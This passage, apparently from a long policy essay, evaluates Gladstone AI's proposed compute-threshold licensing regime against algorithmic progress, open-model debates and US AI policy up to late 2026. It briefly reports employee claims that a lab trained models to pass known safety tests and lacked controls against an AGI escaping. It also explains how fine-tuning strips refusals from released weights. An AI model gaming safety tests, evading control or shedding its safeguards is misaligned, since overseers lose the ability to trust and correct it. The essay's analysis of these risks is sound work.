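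The tier 4 threshold of 10^25 operations also appears in European law, but with a very different consequence. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, noted that the EU's AI Act placed additional requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which then covered three or four systems: GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Inflection 2. The American executive order of October 2023 set the threshold for reporting at 10^26, which no model had yet passed. A company training a model with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would have had extra duties in Europe and nothing to report under the American threshold, but the example in the action plan would have barred it from training the model at all.

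TIME described the example differently, as a ban set just above the level of GPT-4 and Gemini. The table instead puts GPT-4 above the limit by a factor of two. The most likely explanation is that the report used a lower estimate of GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI won't disclose the figure, so a factor of two is well within the uncertainty. With either estimate, the example left almost no room for models better than those already on the market.

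A tier 2 model would also move up to tier 3 if it scored 70% or more on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. This was a sensible precaution against models that learned unusually well from a small training run. But only tier 2 models had to take the exam, so a developer who kept a training run below 10^23 operations would not have to test the model.

### What an 18-month breakout timeline means

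The tiers are designed to control the breakout timeline, which is how long someone outside the licensing system would need to catch up. The example regime aims for 18 months for a model like GPT-4, on worst-case assumptions. The government would have that long to notice and respond if a hostile group started such a project.

A rough calculation, separate from the authors' own modelling, gives a sense of the scale. Let C be the operations required, n the number of chips, p the top speed of each chip and u the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. The time needed is then

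T = C / (n × p × u).

Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for training AI when OpenAI built GPT-4, can do about 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, which is realistic for a well-run project, it does about 5.9 × 10^21 operations in 18 months. Training GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10^25 operations in that time would therefore take roughly 3,600 A100s.

That was far beyond most universities and criminal groups in 2024 but not beyond a government or a large company. The next Nvidia chip, the H100, was about three times as fast, so about 1,100 would have been enough. Meta planned to own 350,000 of them by the end of 2024. If it could have run them all on one job at the same utilisation, it would have matched GPT-4's training run in under two days. An 18-month breakout timeline is plausible only for actors the government can stop from buying or renting more than a few thousand chips. For this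 reason, the authors called control over the spread of hardware perhaps the "most important requirement" for long-term safety.

The calculation also ignores improvements in training methods over the 18 months, which could let a group finish sooner by delaying its start. Suppose the computing power needed falls sixfold each year, a rate that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated from models' test results in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. After a wait of w months, an 18-month run would take 18 / 6^(w/12) months on the same chips. The total time is shortest, at a little over 13 months, when the group waits about six and a half months and then trains for about as long. The warning time is then almost five months shorter than calculated, provided that the group can learn the new methods, as it can if they appear in public papers.

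### The argument over the numbers

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, gave the plan one of its most detailed readings. He already believed that advanced AI might kill everyone, and he thought a tiered system, with licences above one level of computing power and a ban above a higher one, was about the only structure that could work. But he objected to the levels the plan set.

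He mainly objected that the example would have taken the world backwards. GPT-4 and its rivals were already in use, so a ban starting at 10^25 would either force their owners to withdraw them or give those owners a permanent monopoly, since nobody else could legally train an equivalent. He didn't think a leak of GPT-3.5, which he placed in the middle of tier 3, would do much harm. He also expected limits this low to drive AI development out of the United States, mostly to friendly countries such as Britain.

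Mowshowitz suggested raising tier 2 to 10^24 and starting the strict rules of tier 3 no lower than 10^25, or more realistically at 10^26. He considered 10^27 the lowest sane level for an outright ban and thought 10^28 more likely. His ban would have started at a level a hundred or a thousand times higher than the one in the example.

Edouard Harris replied publicly that all the thresholds were examples of how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of limits from the plan's principles. He said that AI was changing so quickly that any specific number might be out of date by the time officials had digested the report, and that the report described its numbers as illustrations in several places. Mowshowitz accepted the correction and said he was sad to have missed it. But he thought the warning needed to appear wherever a reader might see the numbers alone, and that people would treat them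 as a proposal anyway. He added that an example should be the number its author would actually choose.

The facts favour Harris in this exchange. Even the short summary of the plan says the authors expect regulators to set their own thresholds and revise them. Jeremie Harris had also told VentureBeat that they meant to settle the framework and leave some details open. GPT-4 was a natural reference point because, by Edouard's later account, they wrote most of the document in 2023.

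Yet the reply leaves readers without a way to judge the plan. In 2024, a ban at 10^28 would not have affected the industry, while a ban at 10^25 would have stopped the next generation of every leading model. Whether the proposal was moderate or drastic depends almost entirely on the threshold, which Gladstone declined to choose. It did choose the 18-month target for its illustration, and that target, combined with its worst-case assumptions, produced such low numbers. Anyone who finds the numbers absurd should say whether the mistake lies in wanting 18 months' warning, in choosing GPT-4 as the thing to be warned about, or in the assumptions about what an adversary could do. Mowshowitz mostly disputed the choice of GPT-4, and in hindsight he was right that the world could live with GPT-4-level models in general circulation.

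The case for low limits on computing power is stronger than the plan's critics usually allowed. Regulators find it politically much easier to raise a limit than to lower one, since lowering it means telling companies to give up something they already have. If training will become more efficient, a limit has to look too strict at first to be about right a few years later. But most people would find such a limit ridiculous when it was announced, which is a serious weakness in a law that needs votes.

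### Why a fixed limit wears out

Training becomes more efficient when researchers find ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates that correcting this balance cuts the computing power needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models then in use. The correction required no new chips, and anyone who read the DeepMind paper could make it.

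Ho and colleagues needed a common scale to measure such gains across many years, because AI tests go out of date quickly. A test that GPT-3 found hard is trivial for its successors. They collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests and fitted a simple formula in which a model's score depends on the gap between its capability, C_m, and the test's difficulty, D_b:

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, and α_b describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took tests in common with each of them. On this scale the original GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released sixteen months later, gets 1.66.

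Ho and colleagues put every model on one scale and estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by about a factor of six each year. They acknowledge that a single number for capability is a simplification, since some models are better at code and others at images. Their estimate is higher than those in earlier work, though broadly consistent with them.

If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations and the computing needed for the same ability falls sixfold each year, it would take 3.5 × 10^24 operations after one year, which is in tier 3, and 5.8 × 10^23 after two, which is in tier 2. After three years it would take 9.7 × 10^22, just below the lowest line in the table. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, a developer could have matched it by the spring of 2026 without a licence and without taking the exam that would have moved the model up a tier. An 18-month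 run would have needed about 17 A100s instead of 3,600, few enough to fit in three ordinary servers.

A slower rate only delays this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites an estimate for image recognition in which the computing power needed halves every nine months. At that pace, a GPT-4 equivalent would drop out of the banned tier within ten months. It would still be in tier 3 after three years, at 1.3 × 10^24, and in tier 2 after five.

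DeepSeek-V3 broadly fits this trend. It came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and did better on most standard tests, with about a seventh of the estimated computing power. At the sixfold rate, a model that only matched GPT-4 would by then have needed about a twenty-third.

Gladstone AI anticipated this problem, warning in a passage quoted by TIME that if algorithms kept improving, it could "ultimately become impractical" to contain advanced AI by controlling computing power. It therefore raised the idea of restricting research into efficiency. Kembery (2024) argued more generally, in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, that existing proposals assumed dangerous AI would always need enormous infrastructure, and that they might fail if people could train smaller, decentralised models without being detected. A legal limit could even hasten that shift, because a cap on operations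 would give labs a stronger incentive to find ways to do more with fewer.

### Claude models below 10^26

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many far fewer. He added that people often overestimated the figure, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. He also clarified that the count includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

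The threshold of 10^26 operations is less than five times the estimate for training GPT-4. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov thought Claude Opus 4.6 was probably trained with less than 10^26. If so, the advance from GPT-4's four-minute tasks to Opus 4.6's twelve-hour tasks took less than five times the computing power, and most of the improvement must have come from better methods and data.

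This is a problem for Mowshowitz's thresholds as well as Gladstone's. Strict rules starting at 10^26 would have missed most of Anthropic's models in 2026, and a ban at 10^27 would probably have affected none of them. The line at 10^25, which looked extreme in 2024, might still have covered the larger ones. But it would also have made them illegal to build, along with nearly everything else people have found useful in AI since GPT-4. It is hard to believe that any government would have kept such a ban for long.

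Some participants in the LessWrong discussion saw the disclosure as bad news for any international agreement that depends on monitoring large data centres. If leading models need less computing power than people thought, a secret project is easier to run and a pause can't last as long. Nesov was less pessimistic, because Anthropic's statement covered most of its models but not necessarily the strongest, Mythos and Fable, which he thought might well have used more. He guessed that a model at the level of the first Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that recent improvements might cut that to 10^26. That is still a very large training run, so if the worst dangers appear only at that level, monitoring large data centres remains worthwhile for a while.

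The length of the delay depends on the gap in computing power. At a sixfold yearly gain, an actor with a tenth of the leaders' computing power reaches a given level about 15 months after they do, and an actor with a hundredth about two and a half years after. A cap on computing power can therefore give months or a few years for other work, such as improving safety methods or preparing defences. Harris and colleagues described their early controls as a way of gaining time, and the plan is much more convincing as that than as a permanent barrier.

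### Limits that move

A regulator could try to keep up by changing the limit, but it would first have to decide what the limit is for. Keeping a particular ability from anyone without a licence requires lowering the limit by about five sixths every year, while supervising whichever companies are at the frontier requires raising it as they spend more. The action plan's breakout timeline, which is tied to the current best model, mixes the two aims.

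Europe ran into the second problem. In a statement collected in *AI Act Documents*, the people drafting the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI said they had written it for about five to fifteen companies. They warned that the threshold of 10^25, which had suited a time when only a handful of models reached it, might soon be too low to pick out the most advanced ones. A ban at that threshold would have covered the best models of 2024.

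LawAI, a law and AI research institute, recommended using computing power as a first filter and then testing the abilities of the models it flags. It also advised lawmakers to schedule regular reviews and name a body with the expertise to update the definition. FAISA would have been such a body, and this part of the action plan has held up better than its tables. But testing brings back the problem of models coached to pass, and a filter based on computing power will increasingly leave capable models untested.

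In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring models instead by how well they predict text after the first stage of training, before developers teach them to follow instructions or solve problems. Researchers call the prediction error the loss, and a lower loss generally means a more capable model. Unlike a count of operations, the loss reflects better methods as well as bigger budgets. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred it to computing power for this reason, and Mowshowitz called it a good candidate for one measure among several.

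In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems by practising and being scored. A lab could stay within a limit on loss and still produce more capable models by putting more effort into that stage.

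## The case against licensing and against restricting open models

People who opposed any government licensing of AI, or who wanted the strongest models to be free for anyone to download, would have objected even if there were a better way to measure powerful models. Some distrusted the officials who would grant licences and the big companies that would receive them. Others expected China to gain, or didn't believe in the catastrophe that licensing was supposed to prevent.

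Of the objections that American policy has tested since 2024, the fear that the government would use such power badly has held up best. In June 2026 an administration that had rejected AI regulation forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to hold back a third. It has not published the framework it now applies. The brothers' proposal to restrict open models has fared worst, because the best open models now come from China, where an American ban has no force.

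### Open models and the problem of recall

Ben Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI when he commented on the plan's full text. The company is best known for Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download, so a ban on releasing weights would have threatened its business. Edouard Harris replied that most of Brooks's commentary treated the plan's example thresholds as recommendations. That is a fair answer to complaints about the thresholds, but Brooks's main case for open models doesn't depend on them.

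Brooks wrote in his *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that Stability AI believed difficult questions "are best scrutinized out in the open". Someone with a model's weights can study how it fails, adapt it to an unusual job, and run it privately. A hospital, for example, could use one without sending patient records to an outside company. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* adds that useful open models may be hundreds of times smaller than GPT-4 and can run on a phone. The company believes the developers and organisations closest to a problem are the best judges of how to use these models.

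Brooks later moved to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and extended the argument to the most capable models. Brooks warned in *Frontier AI Should Be Open-Source* (2025) that keeping these models behind paywalls because of "speculative risks" could create a "new form of digital feudalism". The Berkman Klein Center's *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) summarized the result as people depending on digital services that they could not "meaningfully inspect, adapt, or control". This objection is about power, so it would apply even if closed models were somewhat safer.

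The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, also saw open source as an important building block for safer AI, and noted that the proposed ban would affect Meta's Llama models. Programmers have long made a similar case for open software, arguing that more readers find more faults. The argument applies less well to AI models, because nobody can read a model's weights and correct them the way a programmer corrects a faulty line of code. Even if a fault is fixed, a criminal who prefers the faulty version can keep his copy.

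The brothers made this proposal reluctantly. Edouard told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that they had spent a long time looking for ways to avoid restricting it. They proposed restrictions anyway because a user with the weights could cheaply remove a model's safeguards. A developer usually makes a model refuse dangerous requests by giving it further training, which adjusts its weights. Anyone who holds the weights can train it a little more, on examples in which it complies, and the refusals largely disappear. A model that looks safe on release may therefore turn out to be dangerous later, when, in Edouard's words, "all you can do is just take the damage."

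He was right that nobody can recall a released model. How much time a ban would gain depends on how soon someone else publishes an equivalent. If that takes five years, defenders have five years to repair vulnerable software and prepare other defences. If a foreign developer does it in six months, the ban gains six months, after which Americans who want an open model will use the foreign one.

When TIME described the proposal to Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he was sympathetic to the idea that open models make the risks harder for policymakers to manage. But he noted that American law has a limited reach and asked whether the open-source community would "move to Europe".

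### Why critics distrusted a licensing agency

In 2023, before Gladstone proposed a licensing agency, Sam Altman asked Congress for one that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Many critics found it suspicious that the head of the leading AI company was asking for licensing.

In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, explained how licensing can go wrong. He published it two weeks before Gladstone delivered the plan, so he was answering Altman rather than the brothers. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. A licence enriches its holder by keeping competitors out, and the holder can spend some of that money on political influence. Broadcasters were supposed to provide a diversity of voices in return for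 their licences. Wheeler writes that, over the years, they got such obligations weakened or removed but kept their licences.

Wheeler also doubted that licences would work for a technology that people could copy. His officials once shut down a pirate radio station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and a cheap transmitter. He expected "pirate AI" to be even easier to set up, since capable open models were already free to download.

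Still, Wheeler thought Altman had "two-thirds of the right idea", because AI did need standards and a new federal agency to enforce them. He wanted the standards to cover everyone and to govern a product's effects. The FCC, for instance, didn't tell the makers of Tickle Me Elmo, a giggling toy, how to design it, but it did require the toy's radio signal to meet the agency's limits. This approach is hard to apply to the brothers' worst fears, because an engineer can measure a toy's signal, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a very capable AI system will accept correction.

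Other opponents worried about small developers. The EFF, a digital rights group, urged the government not to "entrench the biggest companies and gatekeepers" through licensing. The libertarian R Street Institute quoted an open-source developer who said that people working from "dorm rooms and dining tables" could never comply with licensing before release. Gladstone answered that its strict rules would apply only to very large training runs, which small developers don't conduct. But small developers mostly adapt models that larger companies have released, so the exemption for small training runs would do little for them if those companies could no longer publish their weights.

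Some critics also said that large companies were promoting fear of AI. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found Google Brain, argued in 2023 that some of them talked up the risk of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. In an essay that June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared AI safety campaigners to the sincere Baptists who supported Prohibition, and the companies seeking regulation to the bootleggers who profited from it. According to *Joe Rogan on AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Andreessen later celebrated Trump's election on Rogan's show because he opposed the Biden administration's approach to AI regulation.

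Commercial self-interest is a poor explanation for the brothers' proposals. They didn't run a frontier lab, and their example limits would have stopped OpenAI from training its next model. But companies can profit from a regulation even when its advocates are sincere, and a ban at the level of GPT-4 could have given that model's owners the monopoly that Mowshowitz feared.

Mowshowitz, who favoured licensing, thought the plan omitted the best argument against it, that governments are bad at regulating. Lobbyists and legislators rewrite a careful proposal before it passes, officials apply it in unintended ways, and later governments extend it. He still preferred regulation to the alternative. The brothers and Beall answered several other objections in the full text, including the claims that companies could regulate themselves and that catastrophic risks distract from present harms. They addressed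 the risk of bad regulation mainly with safeguards, such as a company's right to sue over an unjustified emergency order. In their summary, Harris and colleagues conceded that some of their recommendations "may be flawed" and that excessive regulation might harm innovation.

### Losing to China

Opponents of licensing argue that if American companies need permission to train and release their models and Chinese companies don't, the Chinese companies will catch up. The United States would then have given up its lead without making the world safer, because the dangerous model would exist anyway.

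Gladstone gave three replies in the full plan. It argued that most American AI companies would be too small for the strict rules to affect them. Where the rules did slow a company down, they would make it bear the burden of risks it now imposes on everyone else, much as a builder has to pay to make a bridge safe. Better security would also help the United States compete, by making it harder for rivals to steal models instead of building their own.

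The reply about security is the most persuasive, but it supports only part of the plan. Tighter security at American labs hurts China and burdens the United States fairly little. A cap on training would hurt the United States and burden China little unless China accepted one too. Gladstone saw a version of this problem in hardware. According to TIME, it warned that overregulation could strengthen foreign chip industries and reduce American influence over the chip supply.

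Jeremie Harris had a different answer for people who mainly wanted AI to advance quickly. He told TIME that one of the worst outcomes would be a catastrophe that "completely shuts down AI research for everybody", so that nobody got the benefits. This is a good point because public reaction to one disaster could damage the industry more than years of licensing, but only people who already think a disaster is reasonably likely will find it persuasive.

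### Hype and a good plan

Many critics didn't think so. Ian Krietzberg's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, an article for the financial news site TheStreet, collected several of their views. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the White House on technology, had said the year before that there was "no science in X risk", meaning the risk of extinction. He wanted governments to deal with the harms AI was already causing. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist formerly at Google, had told the New Yorker that the same people alternated between selling utopia and doom, with money from the billionaires who build the systems. Her accusation about funding doesn't fit Gladstone's report, which the State Department paid for.

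Venkatasubramanian's objection is harder to dismiss, since Gladstone conceded much of it. According to Krietzberg, Gladstone wrote that there was "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely, so it relied on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. A sceptic can reply that lack of evidence on both sides is a poor reason to ban anything. The brothers would say that people aren't usually allowed to run a dangerous machine first and collect the evidence afterwards. The two sides disagree about who has to prove their case, which more data from 2024's models would not have settled.

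David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, thought AGI was a long way off but liked much of the report's plan. He told Krietzberg that there was "certainly" a lot of hype but also "a lot of real-world threats". He approved of protecting the AI supply chain and improving security at the labs, and saw good ideas in all five lines of effort. He also wanted attention paid to biased algorithms, deepfakes and disinformation.

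Bader was pessimistic about enforcement, however, and expected this to be among the hardest regulations to create. His verdict shows that one can support some parts of the plan without supporting others. Someone who expects only cyberattacks and stolen technology has good reason to want better security and better-informed officials, but would have to expect much worse to support a ban on training larger models.

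Bader's doubts about AGI look weaker now that AI systems have gone, in two years, from making frequent elementary mistakes to proving famous theorems. Sceptics can no longer argue that more capable systems are too far off to worry about, though this progress doesn't prove that such systems would escape control.

### Deregulation in 2025

Allen predicted in March 2024 that, without some outside shock, the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban training runs above a fixed size. More than two and a half years later, the United States still has no such ban.

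Within hours of returning to office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had required frontier labs to share safety test results with the government. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) recounts that Trump called this one of his predecessor's most "radical practices" and said it threatened to slow innovation and cede America's lead to China. He was using the argument about China to justify ending a reporting requirement far milder than anything in Gladstone's licensing scheme.

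In July 2025 the White House published a 23-page AI plan, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described as clearly deregulatory. The administration promised to find and remove rules that hindered AI, and to consider withholding federal money from states that regulated it heavily. It also took the opposite position to Gladstone's on open models, arguing that the United States should lead in "open models founded on American values" and that more developers should have access to computing power.

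Some of Gladstone's less controversial ideas closely resemble proposals in the White House plan. The plan called for government experts to evaluate frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, and for defence and intelligence agencies to help AI companies guard against hackers and disloyal employees. It also proposed researching how to control AI systems and exploring chips that can verify their own location. Gladstone had wanted chips to reveal large training runs, which is considerably more intrusive than revealing their location.

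These similarities are weak evidence that the brothers influenced the White House. CSET notes that more than 10,000 people and organisations answered the government's request for ideas, and that better security at the labs was among the popular recommendations. The similarities do suggest that Bader had identified the politically feasible part of Gladstone's plan.

### Where the open models went

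The centre of open AI development moved to China, though Allen had wondered about Europe, and it moved without an American ban. In a post by the programmer Simon Willison, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observes that without the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, the top tier of open models would consist only of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Llama and Gemma had much more restrictive licences than the Chinese models, and Gladstone's proposal might have removed their stronger versions as well.

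American companies use the Chinese models too. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. Stability AI had promised similar benefits from open models, which developers can run on ordinary hardware and adapt to their own needs.

A company that downloads a Chinese model can run it without sending data to China. But the company can't be sure that the model won't insert a hidden weakness into the code it writes, because the training data remains secret, as the post on Willison's site points out. Lambert thought Western labs had a big opportunity to lead in open models. The White House plan encouraged American developers to do so, 16 months after Gladstone suggested possible prison terms for releasing the weights of powerful models.

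The rise of the Chinese models supports Allen and Brooks's argument about the effects of a ban by one country. American restrictions didn't cause China's success, because they never took effect, but a ban would have left American companies with even fewer alternatives to the Chinese models. Their rise doesn't show that releasing powerful models is safe. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British government's AI Security Institute found that the gap in cyber abilities between open and closed models had narrowed that year. If a closed model is too dangerous to release, a narrowing gap means that an open model with the same abilities will arrive sooner.

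That worry became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and gave access to only a few partners. Some people called for limits on open models in response, arguing that an open equivalent would appear before defenders had secured the world's software. Lambert (2026), in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, accepted that Mythos was very strong but thought the critics of open models were basing one broad policy on a collection of unknowns, and that this policy could leave defenders less prepared. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position, in which safety institutes assess models and set risk thresholds, and developers release weights when the evidence justifies it. This is more sensible than a rule based on size alone, though it too works only where developers have to listen to the institutes.

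### June 2026

Mythos was probably the closest thing yet to the outside shock in Allen's forecast. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. As Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order required national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities, then design a framework in which developers could ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to qualify. A participating company would give the government access up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, but Trump declined to sign it because he found it too regulatory, according to the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

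The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and on Fable, the public version. The Brennan Center (2026) described the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Export controls can cover giving foreigners access to a technology as well as shipping it abroad. Anthropic withdrew both models altogether, presumably because it could not quickly keep every foreigner off a public service. They returned on 1 July.

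On 26 June, while they were still unavailable, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

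The White House disputes that this is licensing. In the CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official said that the government does not approve private companies' releases, but two people familiar with the matter said that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models. The official's statement may be formally true, but OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional when it had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market.

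In October, Adam Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) pointed out that the administration still had not released the framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether participating companies could share their models with allied governments. Conner also wrote the piece for the Center for American Progress, a progressive organisation critical of Trump, so the two articles count as one opinion. People with quite different politics shared it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary" system of licensing or preapproval. "Licensing" is a fair word for what happened to these three models, though two episodes in one month don't prove that every future model will need permission.

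### How much of the plan came true

The new system has some of the powers that Gladstone wanted and few of the limits on them.

| Idea in the action plan | American policy by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies need permission to release frontier models | Voluntary on paper, but OpenAI waited for approval of GPT-5.6 |
| Officials can halt a dangerous model | The Commerce Department did so through export controls |
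| Congress creates an agency to write the rules | The executive branch acts without a licensing law and keeps its framework unpublished |
| Companies can sue for losses if an emergency order proves unjustified | No dedicated remedy; Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee access to the courts |
| Computing power determines who needs a licence | The June order relies on a classified test of cyber abilities |
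| The law bans the largest training runs | No limit |
| The law restricts powerful open models | The White House has promoted them since July 2025 |
| An international agency checks compliance | No such agency |

Harris and colleagues had intended something like this only as a first stage, to give Congress time to create a proper agency. The United States adopted a version of that stage after a model frightened officials, but went no further. The brothers had also feared that a voluntary scheme would be too weak. This one had plenty of force, but companies could not see its rules.

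The episode also tested the warning that governments regulate badly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the outcome the "worst version" of licensing, because officials had acted arbitrarily and only after the model was public. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Defense Department at the time, which made people doubt the government's motives. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer said the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". The government hasn't published the standard it applied, so nobody outside it can tell how much it acted out of concern for security and how much because of the feud.

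Events fit the simplest form of the capture theory less well. The two companies that lost control of their launches were among the largest in the industry, and executives across it were unhappy. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that some who had backed Trump's deregulation now thought his interventions were worse than anything Biden had proposed. Large companies could still benefit eventually, because they can afford to negotiate over unpublished rules and startups can't.

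Concern about China continued after the policy changed. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis from the end of June, warned that the new limits could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. The models were unavailable or restricted for only a few weeks, too short a time to judge whether the limits had those effects.

All this weakens the case for leaving AI unregulated as well as the case for licensing. Officials did not need a new licensing agency to restrict Mythos and Fable. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as part of a way of governing that relies on broad presidential discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. A president alarmed by a model may act even if there is no AI law. A statute would at least give a company a published standard to meet and a clearer basis for challenging him in court,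 although he would still appoint the people who applied it.

Some critics of the June actions have therefore asked for a legal version of the same power. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this way. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, if the president discloses the decision and courts can review it. Conner's proposal is close to the emergency power in Gladstone's plan. Conner would apply the same protections to restrictions on open models.

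Congress would also have to make such a law comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. Research papers plainly do count as speech, so Gladstone's idea of blocking publications that make training more efficient would face a harder legal test than its licences. Its limits on computing power depended on blocking those publications.

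## What two hundred interviews can and cannot show

The action plan made news partly because it reported what employees said privately about their own labs' precautions. Research on misaligned AI was already public, but few outsiders had heard these accounts. Gladstone's conversations are good evidence that some well-placed people were seriously worried, but poor evidence of how common the worry was, because Gladstone never published the figures that would show it. Employees have since said similar things under their own names, and two incidents in 2026 made one of the anonymous complaints more credible.

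### Who the two hundred people were

Harris and colleagues say they spoke to the American, British and Canadian governments, large cloud providers, AI safety organisations, experts in security and computing, and "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier labs over thirteen months of work. They describe these exchanges as conversations and say only that they "informed" the plan.

The press made the interviews sound more like a formal study. Egan wrote for CNN, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, that the findings were based on interviews with more than 200 people. Krietzberg described more than 200 interviews with AI researchers, labs and executives, which leaves out the government officials. The number of interviewees who worked at frontier labs may have been much smaller, but a reader could easily conclude that two hundred people who build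 AI had warned about its risks.

The brothers say that State Department officials sat in on meetings at the labs, and that some of the other conversations took place in bars after the official meetings had ended. The officials' presence is a useful check, since the brothers could hardly have invented what their own client heard a company say. But no official could vouch for the conversations in the bars, where employees were freest to criticise their employers.

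### What lab employees said about losing control

TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* gives the fullest public account of the complaints. One person described a "lax approach to safety" at their lab, which did not want to slow its work on more powerful systems. Another said their lab lacked adequate measures to keep an AGI from escaping control, even though the lab thought AGI might arrive soon. An expert with "direct knowledge" of one company's practices believed the company was training its models to pass known safety tests. Others complained of weak security against spies. Gladstone named neither the people nor their companies.

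The most concrete story in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) is about a major lab that tested newly improved AI agents (programs that can take actions on their own) with no monitoring or controls, and without understanding their abilities well. Mowshowitz thought this set a terrible precedent, though the danger at the time was probably minimal. A single honest witness is enough to establish that such a test took place, but whether a lab has a "lax approach" is a matter of judgement, and two people on the same team might disagree about it.

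Part of the plan's case relies on public documents rather than interviews. To show that the labs took loss of control seriously, Harris and colleagues cite Anthropic's safety policy and a July 2023 OpenAI announcement by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who were setting up a team to work on the problem. The private conversations added the more damaging claim that companies were not preparing for a danger they acknowledged.

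The footnotes are less helpful on the risk of AI weapons. The first source the plan cites is *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), an earlier document from the same State Department project. Its summary relies in turn on concerns that lab researchers had voiced "publicly and privately", so the reference leads partly back to the same unnamed people.

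### Three people out of two hundred

Mowshowitz already believed most of what the brothers said about the labs, and other sources had told him that many employees shared these concerns. He still thought the report failed to convince an informed sceptic. The passage on the labs' lack of preparation quoted three people. A sceptic could reasonably assume they were the three most worried of the two hundred, each describing their biggest concern, while the other 197 thought things were fine. He wanted statistics, such as the percentage who thought their own lab was unprepared.

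A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing numbers. Suppose that either half of all lab employees held views as dark as those quoted, or only 2% did. If the authors had spoken to n employees chosen at random, the chance of meeting at least three such people in the 2% case would be

P = 1 − [0.98ⁿ + n(0.02)(0.98)ⁿ⁻¹ + ½n(n − 1)(0.02)²(0.98)ⁿ⁻²].

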